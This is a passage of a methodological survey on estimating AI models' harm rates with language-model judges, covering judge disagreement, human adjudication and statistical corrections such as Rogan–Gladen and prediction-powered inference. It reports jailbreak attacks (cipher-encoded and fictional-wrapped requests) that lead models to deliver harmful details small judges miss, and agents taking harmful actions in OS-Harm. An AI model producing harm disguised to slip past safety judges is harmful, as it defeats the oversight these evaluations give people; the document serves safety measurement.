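Bin Safi emphasises that on the Qwen set, the highest compliance rate is about 25 times the lowest, while the highest non-refusal rate is only 1.6 times the lowest. But the two ranges are almost the same in percentage points, at 23.8 and 23.0. The ratio matters more to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, because compliance rates of 1% and 25% would probably lead to different decisions.

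The treatment of evasion also changes which judges seem strict. As a judge, Qwen3-8B gives the third-lowest compliance rate on the Qwen set but the highest non-refusal rate. The choice has the largest effect on the 100 prompts that hid the request in a code or cipher. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 94 of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to them evasive, 5 gibberish and none compliant, so the attack's success rate is 99% if every non-refusal counts as a success and 0% if only compliance does. Bin Safi recommends reporting both rates, as part of a checklist that a later section discusses.

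The choice of judge affects the comparison between the two tested models much less than it affects their rates. All eight judges give Qwen2.5-7B the higher rate on both measures. The order can reverse only if different judges grade the two models, as might happen when a reader compares two papers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B puts Qwen2.5-7B's compliance at 1.0%, and Claude Opus 5 puts Gemma-3-12B's at 19.9%.

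### How compliance disappeared

To see how the other judges had labelled the compliant answers, Bin Safi used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reference judge, taking the majority of three verdicts per response. The study does not treat these verdicts as the truth. Of the 152 responses in the Qwen set that the reference judge labelled compliant, Gemma-2-9B labelled 14 compliant and 137 evasive, while Llama-3.1-8B labelled 8 compliant, 118 evasive and 26 refusals.

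On the Gemma set, Llama-3.1-8B never used the compliance label. Of the 128 responses that the reference judge labelled compliant, Llama labelled 96 evasive and 32 as refusals. The two judges still agreed on 78.0% of the 900 responses. Most of the responses they agreed on were refusals, and labelling every response a refusal would have matched the reference judge on 71.6%.

The grading instructions probably contributed. They describe evasion as deflecting into fiction, a general overview or disclaimers without actionable details, and several attacks make the model deliver harmful details in those same forms. The instructions also tell the judge to look at substance and ignore form, but the smaller judges mostly failed to do this. The reference judge found 26 compliant answers among the Qwen set's responses to fictional prompts. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B labelled none of these compliant,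 Llama-3.3-70B labelled 2, and gpt-oss-20b labelled all 26.

Bin Safi suggests that small judges are misled by the wrapping when they have to answer in one word without reasoning first, but the study did not test this by changing the instructions. Size alone can't be the explanation, since gpt-oss-20b gave a slightly higher compliance rate than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The same shift appeared with new requests, with a third tested model (Phi-4-mini) and with another small judge, Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B agreed with 2 of the reference judge's 152 compliance labels on the Qwen set and none of the 128 on the Gemma set.

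Counts for each class show the problem without any human labels. On the Gemma set, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 720 answers as refusals, 180 as evasions and none as compliance, while the reference judge's counts were 644, 121 and 128. The first set of counts alone would be reason to read some of the 180 answers labelled evasive.

For studies with several judges, Bin Safi proposes flagging a judge that uses a class no more than a third as often as the judge that uses it second most. Comparing with the judge that uses it most would let one erratic judge set the standard. For instance, ALLaM-2-7B labelled 48% of the Qwen set compliant, and by comparison even Llama-3.3-70B would have looked suspicious. The rule also ignores judges that match the reference judge less often than they would by always giving the same answer.

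The check can miss large disagreements. It applies only when some judge assigns the class to at least 10% of responses, so it flagged no judges on the Phi-4-mini set, although Llama-3.1-8B agreed with only 2 of the 41 compliance labels there. It also didn't flag Llama-3.3-70B on the Gemma set, although that judge agreed with fewer than half of the reference judge's compliance labels. A difference in counts shows only that two judges use a class differently, so someone still has to read the responses to find out which judge is right.

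### Rulings made after the labelling

Researchers often find gaps in their definitions only when they look at the labels. Bin Safi kept Claude Opus 5's labels for the Qwen set from each stage of revision, so the effect of each decision on the same responses is known.

| Stage | Non-refusal rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as first returned | 42.3% | |
| Answers to the opposite question become evasive | 51.2% | +8.9 |
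| Empty answers with a refusal in the hidden reasoning become refusals | 50.4% | −0.8 |
| Three grading sessions reconciled | 58.7% | +8.2 |

The first ruling concerned responses that neither provide anything harmful nor refuse, such as explaining how to protect card data when the request was how to steal it. The original instructions did not cover this case. Together, the revisions raised the non-refusal rate by 16.3 points (95% interval 13.8 to 19.0), while the choice among all eight judges moved it by 23.0 points. The compliance rate barely changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%, because the rulings concerned the line between refusal and evasion.

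The 8.2-point change in the last step deserves some caution because it was not blind. The grader had been told the direction of the earlier bias before reconciling the sessions.

### The human labels

Four volunteers who did not know the study's hypotheses labelled samples from both sets, 188 responses in all. Where two people labelled the same responses, kappa was 0.80 on the Qwen set and 0.70 on the Gemma set. Weighted to represent the full sets, their labels gave compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.2% for Gemma-3-12B. The reference judge's figures on the same samples were 16.5% and 14.9%, and all eight judges were below the human estimate on both sets.

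This supports the suspicion that the low compliance rates are wrong, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Judges were told that a compliant answer must be actionable and specific. The volunteers were given an easier standard, which was whether the person got what they had asked for, even if the answer was brief or common knowledge. The samples are also small. The 95% interval for Gemma-3-12B runs from 18.8% to 40.8%, so the human labels are too imprecise to show whether Qwen2.5-7B complied more often, as all the judges found.

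The middle category also complicates the validation, because a judge's estimated error rates can depend on how researchers match its categories to the human ones. Of 39 sampled Qwen responses that the reference judge considered evasive, the main annotator decided that 13 gave the requested content, 16 sidestepped the request, 3 complied in part and 7 were nonsense. If both sidestepping and partial compliance count as evasion, the annotator agrees with the reference judge on 19 of the 39, or 49%. If sidestepping counts as refusal instead, they agree on only 3, or 8%.

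### Responses without a usable verdict

Phi-4-mini wrote only hidden reasoning and left the visible answer empty in 123 of its 900 responses. Bin Safi's main analysis counts these as refusals, which gives a non-refusal rate of 25.9% under the reference judge. Leaving them out raises the rate to 30.0%, and counting them as gibberish would raise it to 39.6%. Six of the judges counted seven empty answers in the Qwen set as gibberish, but this inconsistency moved the rates for that set by at most 0.8 points because there were so few.

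A usable response can still lack a verdict. The reference judge's provider blocked three responses in one of Bin Safi's sets and one in another. So few cases can't matter much, but a content filter is presumably more likely to block the most harmful text, so leaving out many blocked responses would lower the measured harm rate. Bin Safi records verdicts that a program cannot read under a separate label, which distinguishes judge failures from responses that really are gibberish.

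Incoherent responses are harder to handle, because fine-tuning can make a model both more harmful and less coherent. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, each fine-tuned model produced 1,200 responses, of which 918 were coherent for the aesthetic data set and 1,039 for the scatological one. With weighted scores, 54 and 47 of these were misaligned. That is 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent responses, as in the earlier table, but 4.5% and 3.9% of all responses, so the gap shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.6. Using all responses is reasonable for estimating how often users would meet a misaligned answer, but it would also make a model look safer for producing more incoherent responses.

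*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* excludes incoherent responses and treats refusals differently depending on the behaviour. For dangerous requests, a refusal is the desired outcome and stays in the denominator. For hallucination, the benchmark excludes refusals because they contain no factual claim to check. If a model refused 30 of 100 factual questions and gave 21 false answers to the rest, its hallucination rate would be 21/70, or 30%, compared with 21% if refusals stayed in the denominator. The benchmark also excludes a response when the judge puts less than a quarter of its probability on either a valid score or a refusal.

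These exclusions could distort its comparisons, because fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent responses by as much as 26.5 points for one model, and the misalignment rates before and after could then describe different prompts. The researchers recalculated every change using only the items scored both times. Across 752 combinations of model, data set and behaviour, the new results had a correlation of 1.00 with the originals, so the mismatch in prompts did not cause the pattern of results. The recalculation still leaves out every item that became incoherent after fine-tuning, so it cannot show how harmful the model would have been on those.

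## What human adjudication finds in disputed and undisputed responses

Adjudication measures *w*, the harmful fraction of the disputed responses, instead of assuming it. In the simplest version, a person reads every response the judges disagreed on and labels it harmful or nonharmful. This settles the disputed responses, at least by that person's standards, but doesn't correct the errors that all the judges made.

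### Who decides, and on which responses

Some studies bring in a new person to decide disputes. In others, two people label every response separately and then settle their differences by discussion. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labeled 240 responses this way and still considered 108 ambiguous or partially compliant after the discussion. They could compare only the other 132 with the judges' yes-or-no verdicts, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched their labels on 103. The sample deliberately included many responses the judges disagreed on, so the share of ambiguous ones would be lower in an ordinary set.

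Adjudicators may lean towards a judge's verdict if they can see it, or favour a new defence if they know which responses came from it. For *SARSteer* (2025), a proposed defence for models that take audio input, the annotators did not know which model had responded, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided. They reviewed 500 responses and considered 43 of the judge's 226 harmful verdicts wrong, but only 3 of its 274 safe verdicts. Filling in the whole confusion matrix requires a sample like this one, with both kinds of verdict.

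The design that needs the least human review sends people only the responses that the judges can't settle. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), three judges vote, and people decide only when no label gets two votes or an item is flagged as uncertain. Three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so a response with a two-to-one vote reaches a person only if it is flagged as uncertain.

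In medical research, sending only conflicting results to a further test is called discrepancy or discrepant analysis. A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, advises against it because it gives biased estimates of a test's accuracy, and the US FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* pays special attention to its problems. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test supported the new panel in 55 of 86 conflicting results, but the researchers did not change any result, partly because they had run the third test only on conflicting specimens. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops one remedy, which is to retest a random sample of the matching results as well.

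The same reasoning applies to harm labels. Suppose that a fraction *u* of the responses that both judges labelled harmful are really nonharmful, and a fraction *v* of those that neither judge labelled harmful are really harmful. Then

true harm rate = *a*(1 − *u*) + *ws* + *v*(1 − *a* − *s*).

Adjudicating the disputes estimates only *w*. The last term can be large even when *v* is small, because most responses are usually flagged by neither judge.

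In the invented study of a defence, suppose adjudicators label 40% of the disputed responses harmful in each condition. The harm rate is then 24% without the defence and 21.6% with it, so the defence seems to work. Now suppose they also read the responses that both judges labelled nonharmful, and find harm in 7 of the 350 undefended ones and 32 of the 320 defended ones, perhaps because the defence leads the model to bury harmful details in disclaimers. The rates rise to 25.4% without the defence and 28% with it, so the defence seems to increase harm.

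Reading a sample of the undisputed responses takes less work than reading them all, but an estimate from a small sample can be far off. If people read 50 of the 320 defended ones and found no harm, as many as 17 of the 320 could still be harmful (at 95% confidence), which would add 3.4 percentage points to the harm rate.

### A fifth rater's decisions on disability harms

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested three models for harms to disabled people, such as stereotyping or unsafe advice. Two annotators from a group of four with experience of disability labelled each of the 525 responses, and the pairs disagreed on 143. A fifth rater, who knew neither the model nor which annotators had labelled the response, called 57 of these harmful and 86 safe, so *w* was 0.40.

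The researchers report a harm rate of 17.5% for the 382 undisputed responses, which means 67 were harmful. This count is enough to calculate the harm rate under the other conventions.

| Treatment of the 143 disputed responses | Harmful responses | Harm rate | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as nonharmful | 67 of 525 | 12.8% | calculated |
| Left out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% | reported |
| Decided by the fifth rater | 124 of 525 | 23.6% | reported |
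| Counted as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% | calculated |

The fifth rater found harm in the disputed responses more than twice as often as the annotators had in the undisputed ones, so excluding the disputed responses would have understated the harm rate. A different adjudicator might have raised the rate further. The fifth rater had experience testing models for failures but no experience of living with a disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the type of harm. If *w* had been 0.6, the harm rate would have been 29.1%.

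These disputes may also have no right answer. Agreement was lowest on responses that might express pity (kappa = 0.09), and disabled people themselves disagree about when such responses are harmful. An adjudicator who rules on one of these responses is choosing a definition of harm for the study, and another adjudicator could reasonably choose a different one.

The three models rank in the same order whether the disputes are left out or adjudicated. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest harm rate (25.8% with disputes left out, 32.0% with them adjudicated), followed by Grok-3 (17.1% and 22.9%) and Phi-4 (10.1% and 16.0%). The order might change if every dispute counted as harmful. The paper does not give the number of disputes for each model, but only two sets of whole numbers fit all its percentages. The order holds in one set, but in the other Grok-3 has 64 disputed responses to Llama's 43 and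 would have the higher harm rate, 47.4% to 44.0%.

### How often undisputed verdicts are wrong

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, checked some undisputed verdicts too. They put seven safeguards, including prompt filters and a separate guard model, around a chat model and studied whether pairs of safeguards fail on the same harmful requests. A language-model judge graded each response five times, and the majority verdict counted. In this study, a split response means that a single judge's five verdicts differed.

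One of the researchers then relabelled 618 responses, seeing only the request and the response.

| Type of response | Relabelled | Matches the automated label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's five verdicts were split | 341 | 192 (56%) |
| The judge gave no verdict, so a second judge did | 197 | 151 (77%) |
| The judge's five verdicts were unanimous | 80 | 63 (79%) |

On the split responses, the majority verdict agreed with the annotator's label almost no more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.01), so grading a hard response five times evidently did little to get it right. The annotator also rejected 17 of the 80 unanimous verdicts. That sample is small (the 95% interval for agreement runs from 69% to 86%), and the annotator was not perfectly consistent, changing 9 of 124 labels when relabelling some responses later.

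Measured against the annotator's labels, the automated labels had a precision of 85% and a sensitivity of 69% in this sample. Alotaibi and Ahmed selected the responses that were hardest for their judge to label, so split and missing verdicts made up 87% of the sample. The precision and sensitivity figures therefore do not describe the whole experiment.

Relabelling did not change the main conclusion that no pair of safeguards could be shown to fail together more than two runs of the same attack do without a safeguard. With the original labels, the correlation between two such runs was 0.620, and the pairs of safeguards exceeded it by at most 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty. Using the annotator's labels wherever they existed changed 153 of the 2,400 results to harmful and 60 to nonharmful. The correlation between runs without a safeguard then fell to 0.594, and no pair of safeguards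 exceeded it.

However, this check left 1,816 results unchanged, presumably because nearly all of them had unanimous verdicts. If the annotator had rejected 21% of those too, almost 390 more labels would have changed, compared with the 213 that did. The actual number could be quite different, since the 80 unanimous responses were chosen so that half were harmful. The study's largest effect is less vulnerable to labelling errors, since the guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% mainly by blocking almost every prompt.

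Undisputed verdicts can be much more reliable than this. In the eight-judge data from Wan and colleagues, 9 of the 48 human-labelled successes were outside the 112 disputed responses. One judge, Llama Guard 3, missed only 3 successes, so at most 3 can have been missed by all eight. From these figures, at most 7 of the 928 undisputed verdicts were wrong. Adjudicating only the disputes would have given a success rate of 4.7%, compared with 4.6% from labelling everything. Unanimity is harder to reach among eight different judges than among one judge's repeated verdicts, and most of these responses were probably easy to classify.

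### Disagreements sorted by cause

Two judges can also disagree because they see different evidence. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares two judges that used the same model and the same definition of harm to evaluate software agents. The record judge read the log of the agent's actions and its final message. The state judge saw neither, but could inspect the files and settings the agent left behind. The table shows their verdicts on 147 episodes from OS-Harm, a benchmark with human labels.

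| Verdicts | Episodes | Harmful by the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges: harmful | 38 | 33 |
| Only the record judge: harmful | 9 | 8 |
| Only the state judge: harmful | 15 | 6 |
| Neither judge: harmful | 85 | 14 |

Of the 24 disputed episodes, 14 were harmful, so *w* is 0.58. Using human labels for only those episodes and keeping the judges' verdicts for the rest gives a harm rate of 35.4% (52 of 147), compared with 41.5% (61 of 147) when humans label every episode. The gap comes from errors in the undisputed verdicts, which include 14 missed harms and 5 false alarms. Counting all disputes as harmful gives 42.2%, which is closer to the full human figure, but only because the 10 harmless disputes counted as harmful and the 5 false alarms nearly cancel out the 14 missed harms.

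Setia and colleagues traced the disagreements on this benchmark and two others to several causes. Only the state judge caught harms that looked routine in the log, such as a file copied to an unexpected destination or a decoy payment card saved in place of the user's. Only the record judge caught cases in which the agent followed a harmful instruction but left nothing changed. Both judges missed a case in which the state judge inspected the system before a keylogger had taken effect, and another in which the agent had deleted files and the state judge could not detect that they had ever existed.

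Knowing the cause of a disagreement helps to decide what evidence an adjudicator should see. OS-Harm's annotators labelled the episodes from the record of the agent's actions, so they could not directly see some of the evidence available to the state judge. A few of the state judge's 9 false alarms in the disputed episodes could therefore be real harms that the annotators had no way to see.

Sorting the disputes also exposed a doubtful reference label. In one episode, the label attributes harmful entries in a system file to the agent, but the evidence recorded with the label indicates that the entries were there before the agent started. The state judge had labelled this episode nonharmful, and the study counts that verdict as an error.

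The right convention depends on the data. On the other two benchmarks, which cover file systems and web browsers, all 29 disputed episodes were harmful, so counting disputes as harmful would have been correct. For file systems this was almost inevitable, since 44 of the 45 episodes were harmful.

### Labels only for flagged responses

The near-chance accuracy reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes from a much larger audit. Schwinn and colleagues tested four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They sent some requests unchanged and also used four kinds of attack, such as adding an optimized string of characters or trying many small variations of a prompt.

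A fifth judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, scored every response, and people labelled only those it scored as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses and hired outside labellers for another 4,272. The scale ran from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The researchers measured the four judges' accuracy on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful within every combination of model and attack.

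Accuracy depended on the combination of judge, model and attack. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests, but on 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average. Changing the cut-off score for labelling a response harmful would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

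These results do not show that the judges are near chance on adversarial responses in general. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would label every response in the balanced set harmful and score 50%, however accurate it was elsewhere. For example, if it correctly passed 8,000 refusals, correctly flagged 1,000 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 1,000 others, it would be right on 90% of the 10,000 responses overall.

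The audit also cannot show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the ones it passed. Its sensitivity is therefore unknown, as is the sensitivity of the other four judges outside the flagged responses. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which can arise when the truth is known for only some cases. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a paper on evidence in laboratory medicine, describes retesting conflicting results as another way to introduce bias.

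The audit is still informative about flagged responses, the ones counted in an attack success rate. Many were false alarms, and the other four judges barely distinguished these from the correctly flagged ones, so using one of those judges to recheck StrongREJECT's harmful verdicts would have been a poor substitute for human review.

Schwinn and colleagues also tested whether agreement among the four judges predicts correctness. Their agreement score is 1 if all four give the same verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for a tie. They averaged the score for each of the 100 requests, compared it with the judges' average accuracy, and found no clear trend. The sampling may explain part of this, because on a request where StrongREJECT raised mostly false alarms, judges with similar weaknesses would agree on the wrong verdict.

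The paper contains several inconsistencies. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, says there were four attack methods but describes five, and gives the average accuracy as both 57% and 53%. More importantly, it reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also says that each level of the five-point scale had fewer responses than the one below, so the top three levels could not contain 78% of them. If the percentages are swapped, only about 22% of the StrongREJECT verdicts that people checked were correct, although the paper calls the two groups "relatively balanced".

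### Multiplying by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision. For one tested model, the attack that tries many variations of a prompt has the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The judge's precision must therefore have been lower for this attack than for the others, because multiplying every rate by the same number would not have changed their order.

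The correction removes false alarms but does not add the harmful responses that the judge missed. For judge A in the first section, the corrected rate is 6.3% (32% of 19.6%), while the rate based on the reference labels is 8.3%. The 2-point gap comes from the 20 violations that judge A did not flag. If StrongREJECT misses more harm under some attacks than others, the corrected ranking could also be wrong.

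The judge's precision on single responses can also be the wrong number to use when correcting a success rate that counts requests. Evaluations of these attacks often count a request as a success if the judge flags any response to it. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful and the judge's errors are independent, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, but a request with five has a 71% chance. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. The gain will be smaller if the judge repeats the same mistake on similar responses, which seems likely when they all answer one request.

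A correction that uses both of the judge's error rates can also account for missed harms, but it requires human labels for some of the responses the judge passed.

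## Adjusting a harm rate with an estimated confusion matrix

A full correction subtracts the judge's false alarms and adds the harms it missed. It starts from the first section's equation for the rate that a judge reports. With *p* for that rate, θ for the true harm rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the equation is

*p* = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

Solving it for θ gives

θ = (*p* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

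The numerator subtracts the harm rate the judge would report for a harmless system. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, undoes the shrinkage described in the first section. Epidemiologists call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimate, after the researchers who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

In the invented study of a defence, judge 1 labels 130 of the 500 undefended responses harmful, or 26%. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. The corrected rate is then (0.26 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or 20%. This matches the judge's count, because if 100 of the 500 responses are truly harmful, the judge correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the other 400, for a total of 130.

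Even a very accurate judge's raw harm rate needs correcting when harm is rare. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) gives the example of an antibody test that never misses a case but wrongly flags 1% of people without antibodies. If 1% of the population has antibodies, nearly 2% will test positive. A raw rate is right only when misses and false alarms are equal in number, which for judge 1 happens at a true rate of 50%. Judge 1's raw rate is 6 points too high when the true rate is 20% and 6 points too low when it is 80%.

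### From a calibration set to an interval

Researchers rarely know a judge's error rates, so they estimate them from a calibration set. For judge 1, the steps could go as follows (all the numbers are invented):

1. Draw another 200 responses at random from the undefended system, without regard to the judge's verdicts.
2. Have people label them without seeing those verdicts. They find 40 harmful and 160 nonharmful responses.
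3. Count the judge's correct verdicts in each group. It gets 36 of the 40 and 144 of the 160 right, so both rates are 0.90.
4. Put these rates and the 26% from the 500 test responses into the formula.
5. Calculate an interval that allows for chance in both samples.

For the last step, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an approximate variance. With harmful as the positive class, it is

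variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁]/J²,

where *n* is the number of test responses, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of nonharmful and harmful responses in the calibration set. In the example, the 95% interval is 20% plus or minus 7.1 points. The 500 test responses account for 46% of the variance, the estimate of specificity for 43% and the estimate of sensitivity for only 11%. Specificity matters more because most responses are nonharmful.

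To adjust for small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group in the calibration set, and about two harmful and two nonharmful verdicts to the test set. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. The resulting interval for judge 1 is 12.9% to 27.6%. An ordinary interval around the raw rate of 26% would run from 22.2% to 29.8% and miss the true rate.

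In 10,000 simulated evaluations, each with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels, their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates. The simulated judge misclassified 30% of one class and 10% of the other.

The interval widens quickly as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides by J squared. The table below uses a fixed true rate of 20%, 500 test responses and 200 random calibration labels.

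| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Expected raw rate | 95% interval for the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 23% | 14.7% to 25.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 26% | 12.9% to 27.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 32% | 8.5% to 31.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 38% | 0.9% to 39.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 44% | −20.3% to 60.3% |

### Negative rates and what truncation hides

The last interval includes negative rates, which are impossible. The estimate itself is also negative when the raw rate is below 1 − Sp, according to the documentation for *epi.prev*, epiR's function for estimating disease prevalence. For example, if judge 1 flagged 8% of a system's responses, the corrected rate would be (0.08 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or −2.5%. The estimate exceeds 100% when the raw rate is higher than the judge's sensitivity.

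A slightly negative estimate can be due to chance. If a system's true harm rate is 2%, judge 1 should flag 11.6% of its responses, but in about one in eight samples of 500 responses, it will flag fewer than 10%, which makes the estimate negative. Estimating the specificity from 200 labels makes negative results roughly twice as common. A strongly negative estimate usually means that the error rates from the calibration set do not apply to the test responses.

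Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, which makes a corrected rate of −40% look the same as one of −2%, even though the −40% shows that the correction has failed. This also biases averages upward. With judge 1's error rates known exactly and 500 responses per test, a system that never does harm would have an average corrected rate of about 0.7%, because negative estimates would no longer offset positive ones.

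Truncated intervals can look more precise than they are. Lee and colleagues say that about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval shorter than 10 percentage points in one example. The example has a raw rate of 30%, a specificity of 0.7, a sensitivity of 0.9 and unlimited test responses. The corrected rate is exactly zero, so truncation removes the negative part of the interval, which is more than half of it. With the labels split equally between the classes, their formula gives a width of about 31 points before truncation and 13 after. The advice therefore seems too optimistic even for this example, and it would be a poor guide for a system with a moderate harm rate.

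### Which responses to label, and how many

Because calibration labels are expensive, researchers may label a larger share of the responses that the judge flagged than of those it passed. This distorts both error rates. Suppose they label 100 of the responses that judge 1 flagged and 100 of those it passed. On average, they will find 69 harmful responses in the first group and 3 in the second. The judge's apparent sensitivity is then 96% and its apparent specificity 76%, and the "corrected" harm rate is under 3% instead of 20%. Researchers can fix this by weighting each labelled response by the number of responses it represents, which is 1.3 in the flagged group and 3.7 in the passed group.

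The split between harmful and nonharmful responses matters too. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for choosing it when both error rates are low:

*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1)·√[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

To apply the rule, researchers first label a small pilot set, for example ten responses of each class, and estimate the two error rates from it. For judge 1 and a total of 200 labels, the rule gives 148 nonharmful and 52 harmful responses, with an interval of plus or minus 7.1 points, compared with 7.7 for an equal split. A random sample, with an expected 160 nonharmful and 40 harmful responses, also gives 7.1. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, a random sample has the best split on average, so researchers have little reason to search for extra harmful responses. The exception is when harm is so rare that a random sample might contain none, which would leave the sensitivity unknown.

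More calibration labels help only if the test set is large enough. To narrow judge 1's interval to plus or minus 5 points, researchers would need about 240 labels if the test set has 5,000 responses, but about 2,800 if it has 500. Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos, who studied sample sizes for a survey of toxoplasmosis infection in pregnant women, found that the quality of the information about error rates can also have a very large effect on how many people a survey must test.

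Adding a judge's verdicts can make the estimated harm rate less precise than using the human labels alone. In the invented example, the 200 random human labels give a harm rate of 20%, plus or minus 5.5 points. Adding the judge's 500 verdicts and applying the Rogan–Gladen formula widens the interval to plus or minus 7.1 points. The judge would have to grade about 3,100 responses before the corrected rate became the more precise of the two.

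Lee and colleagues work out when a judge with unlimited test responses can beat the labels used to calibrate it. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ (1 − J²)/(4J²).

To meet Lee and colleagues' condition with a J of 0.8, the true harm rate has to be between 17% and 83%. At a harm rate of 5%, J has to be at least 0.92. This is a serious limitation for safety evaluations, where harm is often rare. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a data set of human preferences between pairs of answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark.

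### When correcting makes the estimate worse

A correction removes bias but adds variance. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and its square root gives a typical error in percentage points. Greiner showed in 2003, by approximation and then by simulation, that the Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites this result as a reason not to apply the correction automatically.

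For judge 1 at a true harm rate of 20%, correction reduces the typical error from 6.3 points to 3.6. At a true rate of 40%, the misses and false alarms nearly cancel, so the raw rate is only 2 points too high on average, and correction increases the typical error from 3.0 points to 3.8. Correction also increases judge 1's typical error at a true rate of 20% if the calibration set has fewer than about 40 labels.

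Even when the errors nearly cancel, the raw rate isn't a safe choice, because researchers would have to know roughly what the true rate is to know that they cancel. Grading more responses also narrows the interval around the raw rate without reducing the bias, so a very large evaluation can produce a narrow interval that excludes the true rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen method uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the calibration responses are a random sample from the system being tested, they also show directly how often that system does harm. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this information by subtracting the judge's average overcount on the calibration responses from its rate on the test set. In the invented calibration set, judge 1 labels 52 of 200 responses harmful and people label 40 harmful, so the judge overcounts by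 6 points. Subtracting 6 points from the judge's test-set rate of 26% gives 20%.

A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate on the labelled set + λ × (judge's rate on the test set − judge's rate on the labelled set).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Researchers choose the λ that gives the lowest variance, which is about 0.48 for judge 1. If the judge flagged 30% of the labelled responses but only 26% of the test responses, the labelled sample would probably contain too many harmful responses. PPI++ would then lower the human rate by 0.48 × 4, or about 1.9 percentage points.

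Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI never has higher variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, and that the two variances are equal only for a perfect judge. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve from the same data. The table shows how far the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate, calculated from their variance formulas for the same setting as before, with a true rate of 20%, 500 test responses and 200 random labels.

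| J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 points | 4.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 0.8 | 7.1 points | 5.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 0.6 | 11.5 points | 7.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.4 | 19.1 points | 8.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 0.2 | 40.3 points | 9.2 points | 5.5 points |

The figure for human labels alone is 5.5 points. In large samples, PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone, because as J falls, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies on those labels. Fiedler describes this as graceful degradation. PPI++ also helps where correction made the estimate worse. At a true rate of 40%, its typical error with judge 1 is 2.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the raw rate.

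Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They took 414 to 494 human comparisons for each of three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, used two language models as judges, and calibrated on a random 10% of the comparisons. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for Rogan–Gladen averaged 76 to 96 points in total width, which rules out almost nothing. The intervals averaged 35 to 44 points for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each calibration set had fewer than 50 labels. Safety judges with higher J would show a smaller gap between the methods.

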